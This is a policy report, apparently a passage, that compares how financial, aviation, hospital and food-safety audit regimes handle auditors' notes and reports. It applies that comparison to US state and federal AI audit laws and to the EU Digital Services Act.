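1. An auditor that learns of a possible illegal act must determine whether one is likely to have occurred and how it might affect the company's accounts.
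2. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor must tell the appropriate managers as soon as practicable and make sure that the audit committee, or the full board if there is no committee, knows about it.
3. The auditor must report its conclusions directly to the board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, management and the board have not taken timely and appropriate action, and the auditor reasonably expects that failure to make it change its standard opinion or resign.
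4. The company must notify the SEC within one business day of receiving that report, and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC within one more business day. Resigning does not remove this duty.

Private parties cannot sue the auditor over what it says in the reports that steps 4 and 5 require. The SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to send one.

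This procedure gives the company several chances to act before the government hears anything. Transluce's right to approach the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board resembles step 3. The last two steps give the board a reason to take such a report seriously, because the matter won't stay inside the company if the board ignores it.

Auditors have rarely reported illegal acts to the SEC. GAO counted 29 reports between January 1996, when the duty to report first applied, and 15 May 2003. Of the 29 companies, ten were under active investigation, eight had faced SEC action, and the SEC had closed the other eleven cases without formal action. The accountants' professional body said the number was low because managers and directors usually deal with an illegal act once they hear of it.

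That may be true, in which case the duty works mostly out of public view. But the SEC had also brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report, so some cases that should have reached it did not. In a single year, roughly 140 of its about 600 enforcement cases involved accounting or auditing. Because the reports are nonpublic, it is hard for outsiders to judge the system. PolicyRisk's *SEC Reinstates Rule for Reporting Ignored Corporate Illegalities* (2025), a summary of an SEC notice, still calls the reports rare.

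### A regulator under pressure

Several proposals for AI audits borrow from this system. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Farley and Lansang's *AI Auditing* (2025) proposes compulsory audits by professional AI auditors under government oversight.

The PCAOB has had a difficult two years. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to fold it into the SEC, but the provision did not survive in the Senate. In January 2026 the SEC cut the PCAOB's budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million (SEC, 2026), and appointed a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, and three other new members. The SEC has also been recruiting for its own audit enforcement group, a possible sign, according to the National Law Review, that it will take over as the main enforcer. Law360's *PCAOB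 Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports a proposal to drop a requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls.

The PCAOB is still operating. In November 2026 it reorganised its enforcement staff into five units, one named "super intelligence" (Bramwell 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). It also approved a plan for 2026 to 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). An AI regulator built on the same lines would also depend on political support for its budget and leadership.

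### Air crashes: open facts and a protected conclusion

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates aviation accidents and recommends safety changes. It cannot fine anyone or write aviation rules. Airlines must notify it of accidents immediately and preserve the wreckage and records. The NTSB can subpoena evidence but also relies heavily on the companies involved.

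Under its party system, the NTSB invites organisations with relevant technical knowledge, such as the aircraft's manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union, to join the investigation. Their engineers work in groups, each led by an NTSB investigator. Parties cannot send lawyers or people who represent insurers or claimants, and they need permission to release information from the investigation. They may check the factual reports for accuracy and submit their own proposed findings, which the NTSB puts in a public file. They take no part in the NTSB's analysis or its vote on the probable cause.

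OpenAI's staff played a role in METR's investigation comparable to a manufacturer's in an NTSB investigation, but OpenAI also limited METR's scope and commented on the drafts in private. The NTSB decides its own scope, and the manufacturer's proposed conclusions are public.

The system still has a conflict of interest. *Safety in the Skies*, a RAND study for the NTSB, warned that the companies helping to find the cause of a crash often expect to be sued over it. The NTSB does sometimes punish a company that takes part in an investigation. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information about the panel that blew out of a 737 MAX 9, because Boeing had discussed the investigation with journalists.

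Under U.S. law, no part of a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report may be admitted or used in a suit for damages arising from the accident. The NTSB's regulations apply this ban to the report containing the Board's conclusions, including the probable cause, but let litigants use its investigators' factual reports. NTSB employees may give depositions about facts in these suits, but they may not offer opinions or appear in court.

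Lawyers disagree about whether the regulation fits the statute. Alan Armstrong Law contrasts the statute's "no part" with the regulation's narrower definition. According to CSH Law's *What Information From an NTSB Report Is Admissible Evidence in Court*, at most the factual portions are admissible. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, a federal court in Washington state struck an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, despite the other side's argument that factual information from an investigation is admissible (Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*). A plaintiff's safest course is to use the investigators' factual reports and hire an expert to reach an independent conclusion.

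Those facts are usually easy to find, because the NTSB publishes its factual reports and many of its interview records online. For cockpit voice recordings, however, it publishes only a transcript of the relevant parts. A judge can order the release of more only after reviewing the material in private and deciding that a fair trial requires it. Federal records schedules, rather than aviation law, set how long the NTSB keeps its own files.

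Protecting people from punishment seems to encourage them to report smaller mistakes. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days and no crime or accident was involved. NASA has received more than two million reports, but there is no comparison group, so nobody knows how many it would have received without the waiver. The system also covers only penalties against individuals and does not protect companies from lawsuits.

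### Hospitals: private analysis, open records

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. Congress responded in 2005 with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, which aims to get hospitals to study their errors without creating evidence for people who sue them.

Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can voluntarily report errors and near misses to a patient safety organisation, an outside body listed by the health department. The Act protects "patient safety work product", which includes these reports, the hospital's deliberations and its analysis of what went wrong. Courts and regulators generally cannot obtain these records. A judge may allow their use in a criminal case, but only after reading them in private and finding that they contain evidence of a crime,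 are material to the case and are not reasonably available elsewhere.

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 does not protect a patient's medical record, billing information or any other original record. The original chart remains open to subpoena even if a hospital copies it into a safety report. Medicare requires hospitals to keep medical records for at least five years, but the Act sets no retention period for a hospital's safety analysis. Reporting is voluntary under the Act, although about half the states require hospitals to report certain serious events to state authorities. A hospital may not punish an employee who reports in good faith.

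Records that serve two purposes are difficult to classify. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not protect incident records that state law required hospitals to make or keep. In 2024 the Eleventh Circuit took a broader view in a case about the Florida hospital group BayCare, holding that information could be privileged even if the hospital also used it for other purposes. An AI law that copied the split between analysis and original records would have the same problem. For example, the estimate of how much of the agents' activity METR's transcripts covered is analysis, but anyone trying to establish the facts would need it.

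Evidence that the privilege increased reporting is weak. In a 2012 report, the health department's inspector general examined cases in which Medicare patients were harmed in October 2008 and found that hospitals' internal systems had captured only 14% of them. Staff did not consider 61% of the events reportable, and did not report another 25% even though they usually reported events of that kind. The events predate the rules that put the Act into effect, but most states already protected hospitals' internal reviews. Better legal protection would not have helped staff who did not recognise an event as reportable.

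When the inspector general surveyed hospitals again in 2019, 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and 80% of those said its feedback had helped to prevent future events. The survey recorded the opinions of hospitals that the scheme protects, and it did not measure patient harm.

Some evidence suggests that hospitals overestimate the legal risk of being open about mistakes. In 2001, the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about its mistakes and offering compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient encounters. They warned that their before-and-after design could not prove that the programme caused the drop, and that claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. Because the programme also offered compensation, the study does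 not show that disclosure alone reduces lawsuits.

Secrecy has also not led hospitals to file the reports that lawmakers expected. A 1986 law gave hospitals some immunity for disciplining doctors and required them to report serious sanctions to a national database. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that by the end of 2007 about half of US hospitals had never reported a sanction. Some may have had nothing to report, but it is unlikely that thousands of hospitals had nothing to report in 17 years.

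### Food auditors must report dangers at once

In 2011, listeria in cantaloupes from Jensen Farms in Colorado killed at least 33 people. Weeks earlier, a private auditor had scored the farm's packing operation 96% and rated it "superior". Private audits usually serve buyers, and no general federal rule requires the auditor to report a danger to the government.

The Food Safety Modernization Act, which Congress passed shortly before the outbreak, created such a duty for one group of auditors. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees a voluntary programme in which accredited auditors examine foreign food producers that sell to the US. If an auditor finds a condition that could cause or contribute to a serious risk to public health, it must notify the FDA immediately. Unlike a financial auditor, it does not have to give the company a chance to fix the problem first. It also does not have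 to decide whether anyone broke the law.

The FDA's third-party food certification programme has two kinds of audit. A regulatory audit determines whether a producer qualifies for a certificate that can help its food enter the US, and the auditor must send the report to the FDA within 45 days. A consultative audit helps a producer prepare for a regulatory one, and its results are for internal use. The FDA can see a consultative report only by using its emergency power to access records, which generally applies when it reasonably believes that food threatens serious harm or death.

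Accredited auditors must notify the FDA of a serious danger whether the audit is consultative or regulatory. A producer can get private advice, but it cannot keep such a danger from the FDA by calling the audit consultative. Auditors must keep records of both kinds of audit for four years, including their observations and correspondence with the producer. The law creates no special privilege for these records in lawsuits, so a plaintiff could seek them through ordinary discovery.

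A producer can avoid the duty by hiring an auditor outside the programme. That gap would matter for AI because developers could commission the most worrying tests as private consulting. There is little evidence on whether the duty discourages producers from using accredited auditors.

Better evidence exists on a related problem, auditors who skew their findings to please the company that pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the pooled pay, which Siegel-Singh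 proposes for AI, and how much from the rechecks. Others can recheck readings only if auditors have to record and share them.

### Four bargains

| | Who can see the notes | How long they last | What someone must report | What a plaintiff can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial audits | The PCAOB and SEC, and plaintiffs by subpoena | Seven years | Unremedied illegal acts, first to the board and then to the SEC | Working papers, but not inspection files |
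| Air crashes | Anyone, for most factual records | Set by federal records schedules | Accidents, by the airline | Facts, but not the NTSB's conclusions |
| Patient safety | The hospital and its patient safety organisation | No period in the 2005 Act | Nothing under the Act, though states may require reports | Original records, but not the analysis |
| Accredited food audits | The FDA, but only in emergencies for consultative audits | Four years | Serious health risks, immediately | Whatever ordinary discovery allows |

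Financial auditors must keep a full file and open it to a regulator, which in return criticises them mostly in private. In aviation, companies contribute engineers to investigations knowing that the official conclusion cannot be used against them in a damages suit, and in return the families of victims get the facts. Hospitals receive the most secrecy and owe the least in return, since they take part voluntarily and the public cannot see whether they learn from their mistakes. Food producers can keep an adviser's findings private unless the adviser finds a serious danger.

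The aviation and hospital arrangements work only if someone has kept a record of the original facts. When the NTSB asked Boeing for its records of the work on the panel that blew out, Boeing said it could find none. OpenAI needed several attempts to assemble a fuller record of what its agents had done. If a law protected an auditor's analysis but did not require the developer to keep its logs, a plaintiff could get neither.

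## What do US audit laws and bills require to be shared, kept and published?

No US law gives AI auditors' notes the kind of protection that Congress gave hospitals' safety analyses or the PCAOB's inspection files. Illinois now requires audits of large developers, California regulates the auditors, and a bill in Congress would do both. Legislators wrote detailed rules for the final audit report but very little about the notes, drafts and messages behind it.

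### How audits entered the law

California made the first attempt to mandate audits when its legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that the bill, with its mandatory audits, would have scored higher on accountability than SB 53, the transparency law California passed a year later.

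A July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required developers to hire outside auditors every year, starting in 2030, to check whether they followed their own safety protocols. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said the delay would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators dropped the requirement before the bill passed, and New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, doesn't require audits either (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

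Illinois became the first state to require independent audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state Senate had passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's audit bill, according to ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*, and an Anthropic official said that it formalised several things leading companies already did voluntarily. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators amended the bill in response to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others about who could act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. They also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 and added that private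 citizens could not sue under the law.

### Illinois: what the auditor sees and writes down

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and they and their affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

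The auditor decides whether a developer has substantially met its duties, which include publishing and following a framework for managing catastrophic risk and publishing a report on each new model. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The auditor does not have to test a model or judge whether the framework is adequate, so a company could pass by following a weak one.

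The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer published under the Act. The Act does not mention interviews with staff or direct use of the models. The developer may restrict how the auditor takes notes and whether it copies, keeps or removes materials. The developer may also require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and to maintain confidentiality. It may impose these conditions only to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety.

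This is almost the reverse of the rule for financial auditors, who must document their work so that an experienced outsider could follow it. An Illinois developer could arrange for its auditor to take away hardly any notes. That would hinder a future plaintiff more than a privilege would, because a judge can inspect privileged notes in private.

An auditor who objects has one argument in the text of the Act, which requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants use that phrase for their own rulebook, which requires them to document their work. But Krywko reported that there is not yet an agreed standard for rigorous AI audits, so the auditor could not point to an equivalent rule for them.

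Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result. The developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year without explaining why, whereas a listed company that changes its financial auditor must disclose certain disagreements with the previous one.

### Illinois: where the report goes

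The lead auditor signs a report that covers:

- whether the developer substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements
- the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework
- the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they had and how the auditor managed them
- the method and the nature of the information reviewed.

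The auditor is not expressly required to list what it requested but did not receive, although a careful auditor could do so when describing its method.

The report goes to the developer first. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the state's Attorney General. If either of them asks to see the report, the developer may still redact it. The Act therefore gives regulators no right to read more of the audit than the public can, whereas Brundage and colleagues suggested giving some regulators unredacted reports.

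Developers may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. This list is much shorter than the one in OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, which extends to "other non-public information". The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as the underlying concern allows. But no official is responsible for checking redactions, and the auditor has no right to challenge them. If the developer has imposed confidentiality, the auditor may not even be able to say that it disagrees. At Anthropic, by contrast, METR can question redactions publicly.

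The developer must keep the full report for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years. Neither the developer nor the auditor has to keep the auditor's notes.

The Attorney General can sue a developer that skips the audit, publishes a deficient document, makes a materially misleading statement or fails to follow its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The audit rule covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The Act has no penalty for an auditor that signs a false report.

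### The Illinois public-records exemption

Illinois, unlike California, has a public-records rule for AI auditors' working papers. The Illinois General Assembly exempted unredacted audit reports held by the two official bodies from public-records requests under the state's Freedom of Information Act. The exemption also covers any "materials, work papers, notes, or derivative documents" that an auditor prepared, if they reach those bodies.

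The exemption is odd because the Act never requires anyone to give the state these papers. The state might get them if an auditor volunteered them and its contract allowed it, or if the Attorney General sued the developer and demanded them in discovery. The drafting is also careless where the same list exempts employees' reports "made under Section 30", because the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20.

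An exemption from a public-records law is also much weaker than a privilege. It controls what officials must release on request, and does not affect copies held by the auditor or developer. Congress made the PCAOB's inspection files privileged as well as confidential, but the Illinois Act has no such wording. Under Section 30, the Act does not limit rights or remedies under existing law. A person injured by a model could not sue for a violation of the Act, but could bring an ordinary negligence claim and subpoena the auditor.

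An Illinois auditor might find that subpoena harder to resist than METR would. The law requires the company to hire the auditor, give it documents and publish its conclusions, so the auditor is more like the accountants in *Arthur Young* than the professors in the Microsoft case.

### California: registered auditors and ten years of records

California will regulate many AI auditors, though it does not require audits. Governor Newsom signed two bills together in September 2026 (CIO Dive). The first, AB 1405, creates a public registry run by the state's Government Operations Agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

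A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI company needs in order to comply with state law. A review of whether a developer follows the framework SB 53 requires would probably count. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack probably would not, because it examined what OpenAI's agents had done rather than whether OpenAI had obeyed the law. The bill also defines an auditor as someone who assesses AI "on behalf of a third party", so an unpaid organisation such as METR might argue that it works on nobody's behalf.

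When auditors register, they must describe the standards they apply and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. The state publishes this, minus trade secrets. After each audit, they must give the company a signed report containing:

1. the scope and objectives
2. the results, with any documentation needed to show their basis
3. measures that would reasonably address each deficiency, where appropriate
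4. whether the company has followed its own safety standards within the scope of the audit
5. the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in its evidence or access.

The fifth item legally requires the kind of warning METR gave voluntarily in August, when it said its transcripts were incomplete. But nobody has to publish the report or send it to the state, so the only people who learn about the gaps may be those who caused them.

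California's rule requires auditors to keep everything they gave the company under the law, and any documentation needed to show the basis of their results, for at least ten years. Financial auditors need only keep their records for seven. However, the California rule does not expressly cover evidence that contradicts the conclusions or disagreements within the audit team, both of which the PCAOB requires financial auditors to record. It is also unclear whether a draft sent to the company for comment counts as given "pursuant to" the law, which requires only the final report.

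Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all based in California, and the duties that an Illinois auditor checks closely resemble those in SB 53, so one audit could easily fall under both states' laws. If a developer used its power under the Illinois law to stop the auditor keeping documents, the auditor might breach the California law. The auditor could use this conflict to negotiate better terms, or it could write a less detailed report that needs less documentation.

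The independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. Auditors cannot have a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, although they can accept reasonable pay. They cannot audit their own work, or discuss a job with the company during the audit. Former company employees who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. An earlier version would also have stopped auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit.

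Legislators removed another clause that could matter more in court. Earlier versions barred auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances. The clause restricted auditors, but it might also have helped developers keep legal advice secret. It would have given AI auditors a statutory duty similar to the accountants' professional rules that helped Dow keep its work-product protection in *Deloitte*. Without it, a developer has to rely on its contract with the auditor.

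Accounting firms still have their professional rules, and the law treats a firm that follows those rules as meeting the legal requirements on independence and report contents. A developer that wants to show an auditor sensitive legal analysis therefore has a reason to prefer an accounting firm to an AI safety specialist.

If someone reports misconduct, the agency may investigate and obtain the information it reasonably needs from the auditor. It can remove an auditor from the registry after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem, and it can refer the case to the Attorney General. The bill has no public-records exemption for audit papers the agency collects this way, so any protection from disclosure would have to come from the state's general exceptions, such as those for trade secrets.

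### What a California audit is worth in court

The second law creates a category of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations, or IVOs. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the final text. The Government Operations Agency must write criteria for approving IVOs by 1 January 2028. The criteria must cover technical expertise, conflicts of interest and freedom from the assessed company's control. No company has to hire an IVO. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

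The agency must also consider "failure to maintain adequate documentation" as a reason to suspend or end an IVO's approval. An IVO would therefore risk its approval if it let a developer forbid it to keep notes. Each IVO reports annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and funding, but it doesn't have to send them its audit results.

The main question during the bill's passage was what a company would get in return for an audit. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names the organisation Fathom as the bill's source. An early version would have made certification a complete defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. The next version replaced that with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a plaintiff could have rebutted. The enacted law provides only that an audit performed to a recognised standard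 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from AI.

That gives developers much less than the original bill would have, and may expose auditors to more subpoenas. Discovery in both federal and state courts starts with relevance. If a developer tells a jury that it passed an audit, the plaintiff will want to know what the auditor examined, what it could not examine, and whether an earlier draft was more critical. The California law declares the audit relevant but does not protect the records that contain those answers.

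Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 could not fill this gap, because California's Evidence Code leaves new privileges to the legislature. The order's expert group was due to report in November 2026 and can recommend changes.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, considers how California should put SB 53 into practice. The writers support the law's approach of letting companies design their own safety practices while the government verifies their claims, but conclude that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". They also warn that early choices, such as how detailed the companies' frameworks must be, will shape the state's approach for years. The level of detail affects auditors directly, because they can only check compliance with specific commitments. The writers have ties to several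 sides of the question, as one works at Transluce and another has since joined Anthropic.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced H.R. 9925, a federal audit bill, on 23 July 2026. It develops one part of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The House sent it to two committees (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)), and it is not law.

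The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two kinds of audit. Section 4 would require an annual compliance audit of any developer with a sufficiently powerful model that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Most of this section closely follows the Illinois law, including the developer's power to restrict note-taking. Unlike the Illinois law, it would give auditors access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as documents.

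Section 5 would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would also have to hire an IVO, which in this bill means an auditor licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The IVO would assess whether the developer's safety measures were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This is much harder to assess than whether the developer followed its own framework.

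Section 5 also differs from the state laws in how it treats the auditor's records:

- The developer could impose only reasonable security rules, "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report.
- The IVO would report at least every six months, and would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
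- Both the IVO and the developer would keep the unredacted report and its supporting materials for at least five years.
- The Under Secretary and the US Attorney General could see all of this on request.
- The Freedom of Information Act would not apply to reports and supporting materials that the Under Secretary received.

Delivering the report to the developer and officials at the same time would limit quiet editing, because the developer could not hold back a finished report or ask for a gentler version before officials saw it. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO in writing how it would respond. The IVO would then have seven days to send the Under Secretary an opinion on whether the response was good enough. Much of an argument like the one METR and OpenAI had over drafts in August would therefore be on record with the regulator.

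The developer would still prepare the public version, and could redact its "risk-prevention mechanisms" as well as trade secrets and security information. Because the audit largely assesses whether those mechanisms work, a developer could try to use this category to justify removing the most important criticism. But officials would have more power to object than in Illinois. The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had joined the scheme, could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide. The auditor and the public could not ask for a review.

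Under Section 4 of the bill, officials who request a compliance audit report would get a redacted copy, as in Illinois. But the section's general rule on redactions would also require a developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it published in redacted form. Section 5's public-records exemption covers only material submitted under Section 5, so only the ordinary federal exemptions, such as the one for confidential commercial information, could protect an unredacted compliance report from release.

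The bill would also protect licensed auditors from lawsuits. Nobody could sue an IVO over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Plaintiffs would get no discovery until the IVO had a chance to ask the judge to dismiss the case. The protection probably doesn't cover harm on a smaller scale, such as the Hugging Face attack may have caused. Someone suing the developer could also still subpoena the file that the bill would require the IVO to keep.

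The bill would displace much of the Illinois law if Congress passed it. Section 9 would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits or incident reporting, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists SB 315, SB 53 and the RAISE Act as examples. California's registry might survive because it puts duties on auditors rather than developers.

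That section addresses a common complaint from industry. Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as an emerging "patchwork"; Illinois and California, for example, may have conflicting rules on keeping documents. Smaller developers worry mainly about cost. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, argues in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, that the spending thresholds spare start-ups from "unnecessary federal red tape".

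OpenAI made some of its commitments on outside assessment under the White House Accord of September 2026. The accord is voluntary, so it cannot create a legal privilege, exempt a record from public-records law or excuse anyone from a subpoena.

### Questions the texts mostly leave open

The table compares the enacted laws and the two audit sections of the FRONTIER Act. "No provision" means the audit rules do not address the point, so existing law would apply.

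| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | FRONTIER Act, Section 4 | FRONTIER Act, Section 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can litigants subpoena audit papers? | No provision | No provision | No provision | No provision | No provision |
| Does giving papers to the government waive privilege? | No provision | No provision | No provision | No provision | No provision |
| Does public-records law exempt them? | Yes, if the state holds them | No provision | No provision | No provision | Yes, if the Under Secretary holds them |
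| May the developer edit drafts? | No provision | No provision, but the auditor must use independent judgement | No provision, but the state must consider whether the IVO is free from the company's control | No provision | No provision, but officials get the final report at the same time as the developer |
| Must anyone keep the auditor's notes? | No | The auditor, for ten years, if needed to support the results | No, but poor documentation can cost an IVO its approval | No | The IVO and developer, for five years, if they support the report |

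Without a rule on subpoenas, auditors' legal position is unchanged, except that a duty to keep records for five or ten years means there will be records to subpoena. California and Section 5 in effect adopt the arrangement for financial auditors, who must keep records that litigants can then request. Illinois largely lets the developer decide how much to keep.

The lack of a rule on waiver matters mostly for legal advice, since audit papers are rarely privileged. If a developer gave its lawyers' analysis of an incident to a regulator, most federal courts would treat the privilege as lost against private plaintiffs too. Congress changed the banking laws in 2006 so that a bank can give privileged documents to its supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else. A similar provision in an AI audit law would make developers less nervous about cooperating, without depriving plaintiffs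 of anything they could otherwise have obtained.

Neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act lists legal privilege as a permitted reason for redaction. If an auditor quoted a developer's legal advice in its report, the developer might therefore have to publish that advice. The developer's safest course would be to withhold the advice from the auditor, as Anthropic does with METR. It could probably do so despite the auditor's broad right of access, because courts are reluctant to read general words in a statute as abolishing attorney-client privilege.

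All five sets of rules would allow most of what happened with drafts at OpenAI in August. A developer could read an early version, correct the facts, suggest changes in tone and send it back. The California laws would forbid an auditor to give up its independent judgement, but an outsider would need the drafts to prove that it had done so. Only the ten-year rule in AB 1405 arguably requires anyone to keep them.

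## What do European Union rules require of auditors and the companies they audit?

The European Union already requires yearly audits with public reports, as Illinois will from 2028. The requirement applies to large online platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online content. In some ways the DSA goes further than any US audit law, since outsiders can read the contract between platform and auditor, and regulators receive the report without redactions. But auditors were cautious in the first audits, even where they had full access.

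The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, examine powerful AI models itself. It leaves the rules for private auditors mostly to a voluntary code.

### The platform audit

The DSA's strictest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act, including its duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children.

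The platform must give the auditor all relevant data, let it onto the premises and answer its questions. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the detailed rules, extends this access to staff, IT systems and testing environments. Under its preamble, a platform should not use contract terms or incentives to influence how the auditor collects and processes evidence. Preambles guide interpretation but do not create duties. Even so, a platform would struggle to justify the limits on note-taking that Illinois allows AI developers to impose.

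To stay independent, an auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audit in the 12 months before or after the audit. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the audit's result.

Under the DSA, the auditor must keep what it learns confidential, even after the audit ends. AI auditors in the US have no such statutory duty. However, the DSA auditor's confidentiality may not interfere with supervision or enforcement. According to Prighter's *Implementation, cooperation, penalties and enforcement*, the Commission can demand information about a suspected infringement from the auditing firm itself. According to Hannes Snellman's *Implementation, cooperation, penalties and enforcement*, the Commission can also inspect the firm's premises, copy its records and fine it up to 1% of its annual income or turnover for false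 or misleading answers.

The regulator can therefore inspect an auditor's working notes, but neither Article 37 nor the delegated regulation requires the auditor to keep them for any set period.

### What goes into the report, and what may come out

The report must contain:

- the auditor's conclusion on each duty ("positive", "positive with comments" or "negative") and an overall opinion
- the method, including how the auditor chose its samples
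- the third parties the auditor consulted and what they contributed
- recommendations, with a timetable, wherever a conclusion is not fully positive
- an explanation of anything the auditor could not audit.

The auditor must also attach its contract with the platform and the documentation and results of its tests. Under similar rules, METR would have had to attach its whole agreement with OpenAI and its test results to the Hugging Face report.

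The delegated regulation requires the auditor to write the report "without interference" from the platform, but does not expressly bar the platform from reading a draft. The platform could presumably correct a date but not press the auditor to soften a conclusion, and the report does not have to record either. Each audit must check whether the platform respected the independence of the previous one. The firm that did the previous audit may make this check itself if it explains how it stayed objective.

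The platform sends the complete report to the Commission and its national regulator, and has three months to publish it. Under Article 42, also in Prighter, it may remove information from the public version on grounds of confidentiality, serious security vulnerabilities, public security or harm to users, but it must give the regulators its reasons.

The European Commission's *Q&A on risk assessment reports, audit reports and audit implementation reports* says that redactions must be exceptional and that the platform must justify each one. Information counts as confidential only if few people know it, its disclosure is liable to cause serious harm, and the interest at stake deserves protection when weighed against the public's interest in publication. The Commission may treat an unjustified redaction as a breach of the Act.

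### What the audits have found

Nineteen services published their first audits in late 2024. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares them with 23 reports from the second round.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Negative overall opinion | 84% of reports | 83% of reports |
| Positive conclusions on individual duties | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
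| Negative | 11% | 6% |

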